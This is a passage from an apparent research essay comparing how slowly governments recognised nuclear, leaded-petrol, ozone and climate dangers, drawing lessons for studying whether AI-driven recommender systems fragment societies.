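Some writers make much larger claims about the film's effect on Reagan. Lowry, in *How ‘The Day After’ brought Americans together*, writes that the film almost surely helped hasten the end of the Cold War. Craig (2023), in *‘The Day After’*, claims more cautiously that the events of that autumn, including the film, led Reagan to reverse his rhetoric and policy.

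Reagan's diary only partly supports the claim that *The Day After* changed his mind. He watched a tape of the film at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October, Reagan (1983) wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed", and people who credit the film with changing his mind usually quote those words. In the same entry, he responded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. In his *Diary Entry* for 18 November, Reagan (1983) called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to present it as a reason to keep existing policy. Two days later, his secretary of state, George Shultz, praised that policy on ABC straight after the broadcast, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Citizens, scientists, US officials respond to 'The Day After'*.

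The November entry contains other possible reasons for a change of course. That day Reagan had a "most sobering" briefing on the American plan for nuclear war. He also wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to reassure them, and discussed with Shultz how to open new channels to Moscow. A history from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, reports that Reagan had been troubled by intelligence from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, that Soviet leaders seriously feared an American first strike. His tone towards Moscow did soften in January 1984. But the treaty usually credited to the film, a ban on a whole class of missiles, came only in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power. The film may well have contributed to Reagan's unease, but the diary gives no reason to rank it above the briefing or the intelligence reports.

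Some of that intelligence may have been misleading. Many historians believe that in November 1983 Soviet leaders mistook a NATO exercise called Able Archer for preparations to attack, and that the world came close to war. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) uses archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that this is a myth. The Soviet system for detecting a surprise attack was still an early research project. If Miles is right, a near miss that never happened may have helped persuade American officials that the danger was real.

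### What remains in 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals in 1972. The last treaty limiting them, New START, was signed in 2010 and allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), this left the two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century.

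By then much of the treaty had stopped working. On-site inspections ended in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, although both sides said they still observed the limits. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for another year, but President Donald Trump ignored the offer. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but the Kremlin replied at the time that any extension would have to be formal. There was still no new treaty by the end of September. In *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, DeCamp (2026) reports that Moscow was still complaining that negotiations had not begun. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) blames the Trump administration for failing to engage constructively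 with either Russia or China.

According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), American officials argue that a treaty with Russia alone makes no sense while China's arsenal grows without limits. China has more than 600 warheads, compared with roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia, and refuses to join. The officials do not say that nuclear weapons have become less dangerous. Whether their argument is a good reason or a pretext, the governments still believe in the danger but have let other aims come first. Governments can apparently continue to recognise a danger after their policies stop reflecting it. The test ban of 1963, which requires much less of its members, is still in force.

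### How far the comparison with fragmentation holds

In a nuclear crisis, everyone knows who has to be persuaded. In October 1962 it was Kennedy, Khrushchev and their advisers. AI-driven fragmentation has many more contributors, including platform owners, advertisers, politicians, foreign propagandists and millions of users who share content. The difference is narrower for recommender systems, because a few companies run the largest ones and a legislature would know which companies to regulate. But changing those systems would not by itself repair trust in newspapers or courts.

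Unlike polarisation, a nuclear war would also begin at a definite moment. The Cuban missile crisis came to a head within two weeks, and nobody could mistake it for normal politics. The yearly growth of the arsenals was a slower danger and more closely resembles fragmentation. Governments agreed to limit it nine years after they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

Both superpowers expected to lose a nuclear war, so each had a selfish reason to avoid one. Almost everyone would also lose if a society collapsed, but platforms and some politicians benefit from division long before that point, so the shared interest in preventing collapse is weaker and more distant.

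The hardest difference to overcome is the lack of shared facts about fragmentation. Miles writes that policymakers around the world knew nuclear war would bring only disaster, and that this common understanding was crucial in preventing it. This is hard to test because deterrence and luck could also explain why no nuclear war happened. But the test ban shows that two enemies can cooperate while agreeing on very little. American and Soviet scientists could each detect most of the other country's nuclear explosions in the air from outside its borders, so neither government had to take the other's word. In the divided town with the river gauge, each camp could buy its own gauge, and the two readings would agree. There is still no agreed measure of division, so if one camp's researchers found that AI was dividing people, the other camp could dismiss the finding.

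### The case in five steps

| Step | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | June 1945 | The Franck report predicts an arms race |
| Believed by experts | 1945–1955 | Hiroshima shows what the bomb can do; leading scientists sign Russell's manifesto |
| Salient to decision makers | 1945–46, then October 1962 | The Baruch plan fails; the Cuban crisis brings war close |
| Given priority | First half of 1963 | Both leaders put limited agreements ahead of their rivalry |
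| Acted on in a binding way | August 1963 | The Partial Test Ban Treaty; limits on arsenals follow in 1972 and lapse in 2026 |

The recognition lag is 18 years if the test ban counts as the first binding action. One could argue for a stricter count of 27 years, because the Franck report warned of an arms race and the test ban did not stop it.

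## Leaded petrol and the ozone layer: two invisible harms recognised at different speeds

Only measurement could reveal how leaded petrol and the gases that thin the ozone layer harmed people, whereas anyone who saw Hiroshima could tell what the bomb had done. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, and his colleagues found that a lead compound made engines run better. Later that decade he led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-thinning gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont, a chemical company with close ties to General Motors, manufactured both products. The United States took 51 years from the first warning to restrict lead in petrol nationally, but only four to ban most CFC sprays.

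### A known poison in a new fuel

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to outsell Ford with more powerful cars, but their engines "knocked" because the fuel ignited too early. The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* (2021) dates the solution to 9 December 1921, when researchers in Dayton, Ohio, added tetraethyl lead to the fuel of a test engine. Physicians had known since antiquity that lead is poisonous. General Motors and its partners founded the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and kept "lead" out of the company's name and advertisements.

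The first warning came before leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. According to *A 'gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985), the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. The Surgeon General, who ran the service, asked DuPont whether anyone had considered the public's health. Midgley replied that the companies had thought about it very seriously, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He said the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect.

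General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. By the summer of 1924 the contract required the bureau to get Ethyl's approval before publishing its papers. That October, five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died within days of one another after handling tetraethyl lead, and another 35 of the 49 employees there had hallucinations, tremors and other severe symptoms. Newspapers printed photographs of men in straitjackets. New York, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines published preliminary results that cleared the exhaust fumes. Midgley, who had taken a long holiday in Florida about a year earlier to recover from lead poisoning, washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to show that it was harmless.

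In May 1925 the Surgeon General invited industry, labour and public health experts to a conference in Washington. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and asked whether the country should give it up because some laboratory animals had died. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed. He wanted the companies to prove leaded petrol was safe. Most of the health experts thought a ban would need proof of harm, and nobody had yet shown that exhaust fumes had poisoned a passer-by.

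Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee had seven months and examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, some of whom had used leaded petrol for two years. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for further research. Many members privately thought the study was "half baked", according to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*. A short study of grown men could hardly have detected slow damage to children. Sales resumed, and the government never carried out the research the committee had asked for.

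### Forty years of research paid for by the industry

For the next four decades the companies that sold the additive paid for almost all the research on it. The leading expert, the toxicologist Robert Kehoe, ran a laboratory in Cincinnati that General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl had funded. He compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant who did not. Both groups excreted lead, so he concluded that lead was naturally present in the body and could not do much harm. Critics pointed out that everyone in the plant might have breathed the fumes. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and took the lead he found in them as confirmation, although their food and utensils also contained lead.

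Kehoe had no way to tell a natural level of lead from a common one. His mistake resembles the shifting baseline in fisheries, except that the baseline had moved long before anyone measured it. He might have made the same mistake with public money, but then other laboratories would have had the means to check his work. Fossil-fuel companies later had to cast doubt on other people's climate research, whereas the lead companies paid for most of the research on lead themselves. The Federal Trade Commission also helped the lead companies in 1936, when it ordered competitors to stop disparaging leaded petrol and declared it entirely safe for the public. Leaded petrol made up 90% of American petrol between 1930 and 1976, according to *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005).

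The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. To calculate the age of the Earth, he needed to measure tiny amounts of lead in rocks, but lead from outside kept contaminating his samples. He went on to measure lead in ancient mummies and in Greenland ice, where each layer records the air of a particular period. He and his colleagues estimated that people in industrial societies carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Patterson published his argument in 1965, after Kehoe had reviewed the manuscript and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it.

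Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report that Patterson refused research money from Ethyl and then lost a long-standing contract with the Public Health Service and another with the American Petroleum Institute. The timing is suspicious but does not prove that Ethyl was responsible. Patterson had refuted Kehoe's main argument by showing that the amount of lead in people's bodies was unnatural, but he had not shown how much harm that lead did.

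### How lead left petrol

In 1970 Congress passed a stricter Clean Air Act, and General Motors announced that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters to meet it. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so the company that had introduced leaded petrol now needed to get rid of it. General Motors had already sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. Officials at the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worried that lead would return if someone invented a converter that tolerated it, so they insisted on a separate rule to protect health. The agency issued the rule in December 1973. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won at first, but in 1976 an appeals court upheld the rule and held that regulators could act before anyone had proved harm. Most of the experts had taken the opposite position in 1925.

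The best-known study of children came later, in 1979, when the paediatrician Herbert Needleman and his colleagues published an analysis of milk teeth from more than 2,000 children. Teeth store lead for years, whereas a blood test mostly reflects recent exposure. Children with a lot of lead in their teeth scored about five points lower on IQ tests than children with little. The study strengthened the case for removing lead altogether, but it could not have prompted the rule that the EPA had issued six years earlier.

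A loss of five IQ points is too small for a parent or teacher to notice in one child, but it matters a great deal in a population. IQ tests have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of children score below 70 and the same share score above 130. If the mean falls to 95 and the spread stays the same, the share below 70 roughly doubles to 4.8% and the share above 130 falls to 1.0%.

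Needleman was a party to the dispute, and the lead industry attacked his work fiercely, but the case against lead does not depend on his findings. A 2005 pooled analysis of seven groups of children found that IQ was about six points lower at a blood lead level of 10 micrograms per decilitre than at levels below 1. The average American child's level fell from 13.7 in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. Manufacturers also stopped using lead in food cans and house paint during those years, but petrol was clearly a major source. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American petrol halved, and the average level in people's blood fell by 37%.

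In 2022, the sociologists Michael McFarland and Matthew Hauer and the psychologist Aaron Reuben made a more recent estimate by combining national blood surveys with records of petrol sales. They calculated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, and by almost six points for those born in the late 1960s. The surveys began only in 1976, so the researchers had to infer older people's exposure from how much leaded petrol was sold when they were small. Blood tests cannot show whether lead came from exhaust fumes, paint or pipes. It is also unclear how much of the link between lead and IQ is causal, since poor families more often lived near busy roads or in homes with old paint. Studies adjust for income and parents' intelligence, but never perfectly. The total loss could be much higher or lower, though it would be surprising if it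 were close to zero.

The United States finished removing lead from petrol for cars in the mid-1990s. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

### A prediction about spray cans

In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a warning about CFCs. They had not observed any damage. They had asked what happens to gases that nothing on the ground destroys, and worked out the answer in steps:

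1. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground. This made them safe to use in a kitchen, but it also means that they stay in the air for decades and slowly drift upwards.
2. High in the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and leaves ordinary oxygen behind: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a single oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.
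5. The chlorine atom is now free to attack another ozone molecule, and can repeat the cycle many thousands of times.

Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer, more cataracts and poorer crops. In 1975 DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were a danger to health, and argued that no such evidence existed yet. The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory in 1976. By then many Americans had already switched to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone that they could confidently blame on CFCs.

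Progress then stalled. The bans did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners or foams, and most of Western Europe kept its CFC sprays. As chemists revised their models, the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes by the early 1980s. If nothing else had happened, the warning about CFCs might now be a standard example of exaggeration.

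### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. The team had a baseline because they had used the same kind of ground instrument there since the 1950s. Even so, Farman at first suspected a faulty instrument and waited for a replacement to confirm the readings.

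An American satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. Its software flagged the low readings as probable errors, because nobody had ever recorded such low values, but did not discard them, as a popular story claims. NASA scientists noticed the flags in 1984 and compared the readings with those of a ground instrument at the South Pole, which wrongly showed normal ozone. The check delayed them, and they were preparing to present their data when the British paper appeared. Once they had confirmed its findings, they could use the satellite data to show that the thinning covered an area the size of a continent, and maps of the "hole" soon appeared in newspapers and on television.

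In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits on CFCs, partly because of the ozone hole and partly for commercial reasons. The company feared that Congress would restrict American producers alone and leave their European rivals free to sell. It had also told officials that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. A treaty that made CFCs scarce everywhere would restrict those rivals too and create that market. DuPont did not promise to stop producing CFCs altogether until March 1988.

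Governments had already signed the Vienna Convention in 1985, which recognised ozone depletion as a global problem but set no limits. The Montreal Protocol, signed on 16 September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had still not established that CFCs caused the hole. Aircraft flying through it that month measured high levels of chlorine monoxide where ozone was missing, and researchers later worked out that ice clouds in the polar stratosphere speed up the reactions. The protocol allowed members to tighten the limits as the science improved, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

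The treaty has worked, but the ozone layer is recovering slowly. The official 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Since about 2000, the level of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica has fallen roughly a third of the way back to its earlier level. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover later, by the 2070s. The protocol exempts CFCs and similar substances that factories use to make other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the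 Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that emissions from this exempted use are delaying recovery. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, as IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) reports. A year later, an unusually strong ring of polar winds produced the seventh largest in 48 years, according to dpa-AFX's *2026 Ozone Hole Seventh Largest By Area* (2026). Without a long record, people could have concluded from the 2025 hole that the problem was over, or from the 2026 hole that the treaty had failed.

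### Why one warning worked sooner

The picture of the ozone hole, often credited with saving the ozone layer, probably helped to bring about the Montreal Protocol, but the United States banned CFC sprays seven years before the hole was discovered. In the case of leaded petrol, photographs of men in straitjackets led to bans within weeks. But they showed what the pure additive did to the people who made it, so industry could accept that factories were dangerous, blame careless workers and insist that the danger did not extend to the street.

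Fear of skin cancer is a better candidate. Cancer inspires the kind of dread that Slovic's surveys describe, whereas doctors do not diagnose the loss of a few IQ points, and its victims are hard to identify. This may explain why American consumers gave up sprays so readily. It does not explain why Britain and France, which both had large CFC producers, resisted strict limits well into the 1980s, since their citizens could get skin cancer too.

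Substitutes mattered in both cases, but their existence was not enough. Replacing a spray can with a roll-on cost almost nothing, which made the 1978 ban on CFC aerosols easy. Leaded petrol had a substitute from the start. In October 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol blended with 30% alcohol and praised the fuel's advantages. By April 1925 he and his superior, Charles Kettering, were telling the public that there was no known alternative to lead. Alcohol was more expensive, but the companies could also make much more money from an additive they controlled than from a fuel any farmer could distil. DuPont, by contrast, expected to sell the replacements for CFCs. A substitute seems to speed up action when a powerful company stands to gain from it, as General Motors did once it needed unleaded petrol for its catalytic converters.

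The number of producers explains little of the difference in speed. CFCs had few main manufacturers, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. But only four American companies made lead additives when the EPA issued its rule, and even fewer did in the 1920s. A rule is easier to enforce when there are few producers, but it is also easier for them to agree on what to say.

The clearest difference was that outside scientists could check the companies' claims about CFCs much more easily than those about lead. CFC manufacturers paid for research too, but NASA, the National Academy of Sciences and many universities studied the ozone layer with public money, and no company could veto what they published. The British team in Antarctica also took its measurements independently of the manufacturers. In 1935 a doctor who doubted Kehoe would have needed a laboratory, a sensitive method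 and years of funding, which the government was not offering. Independent measurement has been just as important since 1987. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) credits continuous monitoring with a key role in judging whether the protocol was working and in revising it.

A sceptic could argue that the decade mattered more than any of this, and that is probably a large part of the truth. The United States restricted lead in 1973 and CFC sprays in 1978, only five years apart, after Americans had used leaded petrol for 50 years and CFCs for almost as long. On this view, neither substance could have been restricted before the environmental movement and the EPA existed, and the ozone warning happened to come after both. The ozone case was also a success only from 1974, because nobody had noticed the danger for more than 40 years before that. But public funding for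 independent research also changed around 1970, so the two explanations overlap, and two cases are too few to separate them.

Independent evidence was not enough either. In Britain, a scientific committee reviewed the evidence on lead in 1980 but reached no clear conclusion about low doses, and the government decided against lead-free petrol. Then a well-funded campaign group, CLEAR, put the issue in the newspapers. When a royal commission recommended lead-free petrol in April 1983, shortly before a general election, ministers accepted within half an hour. Some luck also helped. Germany, which had first limited lead in 1972, backed the British proposal in the European Community partly because it had concluded from its dying forests that cars needed catalytic converters.

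### What this implies for fragmentation

Researchers who want to know whether AI is dividing people face some of the difficulties Patterson faced. Platform companies hold most of the data on what their systems show to whom, and outsiders cannot collect it themselves. Comparison groups are also hard to find, because people who never use social media still live among relatives, journalists and politicians who do. Kehoe's study had a similar problem, since the workers he treated as unexposed breathed the same plant's air. The closest equivalent to the Halley Bay record is a survey that has used the same questions for decades, which can show whether dislike between parties has grown but not what caused it.

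Substitutes exist here too, since a platform could show posts in order of date instead of predicted engagement. Whether this would reduce division has to be tested, and platforms that sell attention have little reason to test it. DuPont eventually had an interest in making the move away from CFCs compulsory, but no company has an obvious interest in making this change compulsory. None of this shows that the platforms' products are harmful. Kehoe's assurances about leaded petrol were worthless because almost nobody else had studied it, but if nobody has studied a product, its critics don't know whether it is harmful either.

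### Both cases in five steps

| Step | Leaded petrol in the United States | Ozone layer |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | October 1922: Clark warns the Public Health Service | June 1974: Molina and Rowland publish their mechanism |
| Believed by experts | Disputed in 1925; widely accepted during the 1970s | 1976: the National Academy of Sciences broadly agrees; the cause of the hole becomes clear in 1987–88 |
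| Salient to decision makers | 1924–25, then again from 1966, when the Senate holds hearings | 1974–78, then again from 1985 |
| Given priority | 1970–73: clean air law, converters and a separate health rule | 1977–78 for sprays; 1986–87 for CFCs in general |
| Acted on in a binding way | December 1973: the EPA limits lead in petrol | 1978: the United States bans most CFC sprays; 1987: the Montreal Protocol |
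| Recognition lag | 51 years | 4 years to the spray ban, 13 to the treaty |

The lag for lead would be only two years if the local bans of 1924 counted, but New York's lasted little more than three years and most of the others ended sooner. The lag would be eight years, similar to that for ozone, if Clark's warning were treated as an informed guess and the count began with Patterson's paper of 1965, arguably the first solid evidence against Kehoe's position. But this count leaves out the four decades in which the government could have paid for the research its own committee had requested. The last sale of leaded petrol for cars, in Algeria, came 99 years after Clark's warning.

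## Climate change: recognition that split along party lines

The makers of leaded petrol paid for most of the research on it for forty years, but no company had that kind of control over climate science, which governments funded and journals published. By 1992 American leaders of both parties had accepted that greenhouse gases were a danger. Over the next three decades, their supporters came to disagree sharply about that danger. In February 2026 the United States repealed the legal basis of its climate rules for vehicles and gave notice that it was leaving a climate treaty signed by a Republican president.

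### From a president's advisers to a world treaty

In November 1965 scientists advising President Lyndon Johnson warned that burning coal, oil and gas was adding carbon dioxide to the air, which would trap heat and might noticeably change the climate by 2000. The only remedy they discussed was scattering reflective particles over the oceans, and they did not suggest burning less fuel.

In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed the available climate models and estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Later assessments have narrowed the range and kept the central figure.

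The danger came to politicians' attention in the hot, dry summer of 1988. On 23 June the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. That August George H. W. Bush, the Republican presidential candidate, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". As president he signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992, and the Senate approved it within months with little dispute. The treaty was meant to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but it did not oblige any country to cut emissions by a particular amount.

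### What Exxon's scientists projected

Oil companies were following the same science. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected all 16 known warming projections that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, reported between 1977 and 2003. The projections appeared in seven internal memos and five published papers. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them and took the others from outside research.

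The researchers counted a projection as accurate if its warming trend differed from the observed one by no more than the statistical uncertainty. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) passed. Some graphs showed several future emissions scenarios, and when the researchers counted each graph or table only once, ten of 12 (83%) passed.

A vague projection passes that test more easily than a precise one, so they also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's error with the error of assuming no warming at all. If a model projects warming of 0.15°C a decade and the planet warms by 0.20°C, the model's error is a quarter of the error from assuming no warming, so it scores 75%. The 16 projections averaged 67%, and those from the company's own models averaged 72%. The projections Hansen showed Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the scenario.

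In public, Exxon emphasised doubt. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, denied that there was "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". Supran and Oreskes have advised people suing the company, but anyone can check the documents they used. Exxon's scientists knew no more than other scientists did. They projected an average of 0.20°C of warming a decade, which matched projections from universities and government laboratories. The documents are therefore strong evidence about the company's candour, but governments did not need them to see the danger.

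### How the parties moved apart

In the late 1990s, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told the polling company Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. In March 2026, 82% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said so, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The parties have also diverged on the cause of warming since Gallup first asked about it in 2001.

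The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) let people answer that they were not sure or that there was no solid evidence of warming, and fewer in both parties blamed human activity. Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025) asked only whether there was solid evidence of rising temperatures. About half of Republicans said there was, as did 77% of respondents nationally, the highest share since the survey began in 2008. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) gives Pew's results on policy.

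| Share who agree | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity is the main cause of warming | Gallup, 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| The same | Gallup, 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |
| The same, with more answers on offer | Pew Research Center, 2026 | 75% | 21% | 54 |
| There is solid evidence of warming | Muhlenberg College, 2025 | 94% | 52% | 42 |
| The federal government should do more | Pew, in Insurance Journal, 2026 | 87% | 31% | 56 |

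Most Americans still recognise that human activity is warming the climate. In Gallup's 2026 poll 64% said so, well above the low of 50% in 2010, and 44% worried a great deal about warming, close to the record high. Among Republicans, however, only 6% worried a great deal, the lowest figure yet. Some of the gap between the parties may also come from people switching parties. A Republican who accepted the science in 2001 and later became a Democrat would have widened the gap without changing her mind about the climate.

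Views on climate change did not split this sharply along party lines everywhere. In a 2018 paper comparing 25 countries, the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and two colleagues found that the link between conservative views and doubt about climate change was strongest and most consistent in the United States, and weak in most of the others. In Britain, the Conservative prime minister Margaret Thatcher warned of global warming in 1988. Only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act of 2008, which made emission cuts a legal duty. Conservative voters were more doubtful than Labour voters, but the gap was much smaller than the one in the United States. British leaders remained in agreement until October 2025, when the Conservatives promised to repeal the act.

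### More knowledge and more disagreement

The gap between American parties on the cause of climate change is wider among people with more education. In Pew Research Center's survey, 90% of Democrats with a postgraduate degree blamed human activity, compared with 63% of those with no more than a high school diploma. Among Republicans, the share was about one in five at every level of education, and those with postgraduate degrees were more likely than less educated Republicans to attribute climate change to natural patterns.

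Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,540 Americans for *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*. Participants rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, answered basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and solved short maths problems. The researchers grouped them by values instead of party. "Hierarchical individualists", who respect rank and dislike interference with business, rated the risk at 3.15 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians", who want more equality and collective provision, rated it at 7.4.

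People with better scores worried slightly more if they were egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and less if they were hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the gap between the groups was widest among those who knew the most. If people underrated the risk because they didn't understand the science, worry should have risen with scores in both groups. But the correlations account for less than 2% of the variation in worry within either group, so knowledge widened a gap that was already large.

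Kahan and colleagues explained the result by identity-protective reasoning, in which people interpret evidence in ways that protect their standing in their own group. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about the climate may lose friends, while his opinion alone has no effect on the climate. It makes sense for him to believe what his colleagues believe, but everyone suffers if millions of people reason this way. People who are good with numbers are better at finding arguments for their group's view. The researchers called this interpretation provisional and asked for experiments.

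Kahan and three colleagues later ran an experiment with 1,111 Americans. Some participants saw the results of a fictional trial in which 223 of the 298 patients who used a skin cream improved, as did 107 of the 128 who did not use it. A smaller share of the users improved (75%, compared with 84% of the others), so anyone who compared only the 223 with the 107 would wrongly conclude that the cream worked. Other participants saw similar figures, presented as data on whether crime had fallen in cities that banned concealed handguns. People with more mathematical skill interpreted the skin cream figures more accurately. With the handgun figures, their skill helped mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so they disagreed with one another more than people with less skill did.

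Later work casts doubt on both the result and the explanation. In a large representative sample of Americans, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in 2023. James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that people who want only to be accurate can still grow further apart in their beliefs if they trust different sources. For example, two neighbours might read the same NASA report, one believing that the agency is honest and the other that its scientists exaggerate to win grants. The first would become more worried and the second more suspicious, though neither would be protecting an identity. Kahan's survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the one based on trust more closely resembles fragmentation.

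### Did voters follow their leaders?

A simpler explanation is that most people know little about the climate and take their opinions from politicians they already support. This would also explain much of Kahan's pattern, because educated people tend to follow politics more closely and have a better idea of what their side thinks.

In the autumn of 1997 the Democratic administration of Bill Clinton campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, which would set binding emission limits for industrial countries. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and two colleagues surveyed Americans just before and just after the debate. Overall opinion hardly moved, but strong Democrats shifted towards the administration's position and strong Republicans shifted away from it. The science did not change in those few months, so the political argument is the most likely cause. Britain also supports this explanation, because its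 voters stayed closer together while its leaders agreed, but the two countries also differ in their media and in the power of their oil industries.

Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared decades of American news coverage with polls and found that Republicans' doubts about climate change tended to follow statements by Democratic politicians more than statements by Republican ones. If they are right, Republicans were partly reacting against Democrats who warned about climate change, rather than just copying their own leaders. A well-known Democrat who publicised the danger may therefore have reduced recognition of it among Republicans.

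Funded campaigns probably helped to spread doubt. Supran and Oreskes found in 2017 that most of the public statements they examined from Mobil and ExxonMobil promoted doubt, although the companies' scientists accepted the evidence. Democrats could see the same advertisements, yet their acceptance of the science rose, so the campaigns must have worked mainly on people already inclined to trust business or distrust environmentalists, or on the politicians those people trusted.

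Political leadership explains the timing of the split and the differences between countries better than identity does. But identity or trust is still needed to explain why voters listened to one set of leaders and dismissed the other.

### Lost policies and cheaper power

Congress had paid for climate research since the late 1970s without directing agencies to cut emissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act*. Binding limits instead followed from a 2007 Supreme Court ruling that greenhouse gases from vehicles count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. In 2009 the EPA issued an "endangerment finding", an official judgement that these gases threaten public health and welfare, and from 2010 it set limits for new vehicles.

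On 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded the finding and repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, which an agency can do without a vote in Congress. Its stated reason, in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, is that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set them. The law firm Jackson Walker, in *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards*, describes this as a strategy to avoid debating climate science. According to the American Public Power Association, the agency also said that eliminating all emissions from American vehicles would have no material effect on the climate. Governments could say the same about most single sources of emissions, and the refinery worker could say it about his own opinion.

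The repeal took effect on 20 April (Chemnick 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*), and states and campaign groups challenged it. On 5 October a federal appeals panel refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young people pursue their case (Lotshaw 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*).

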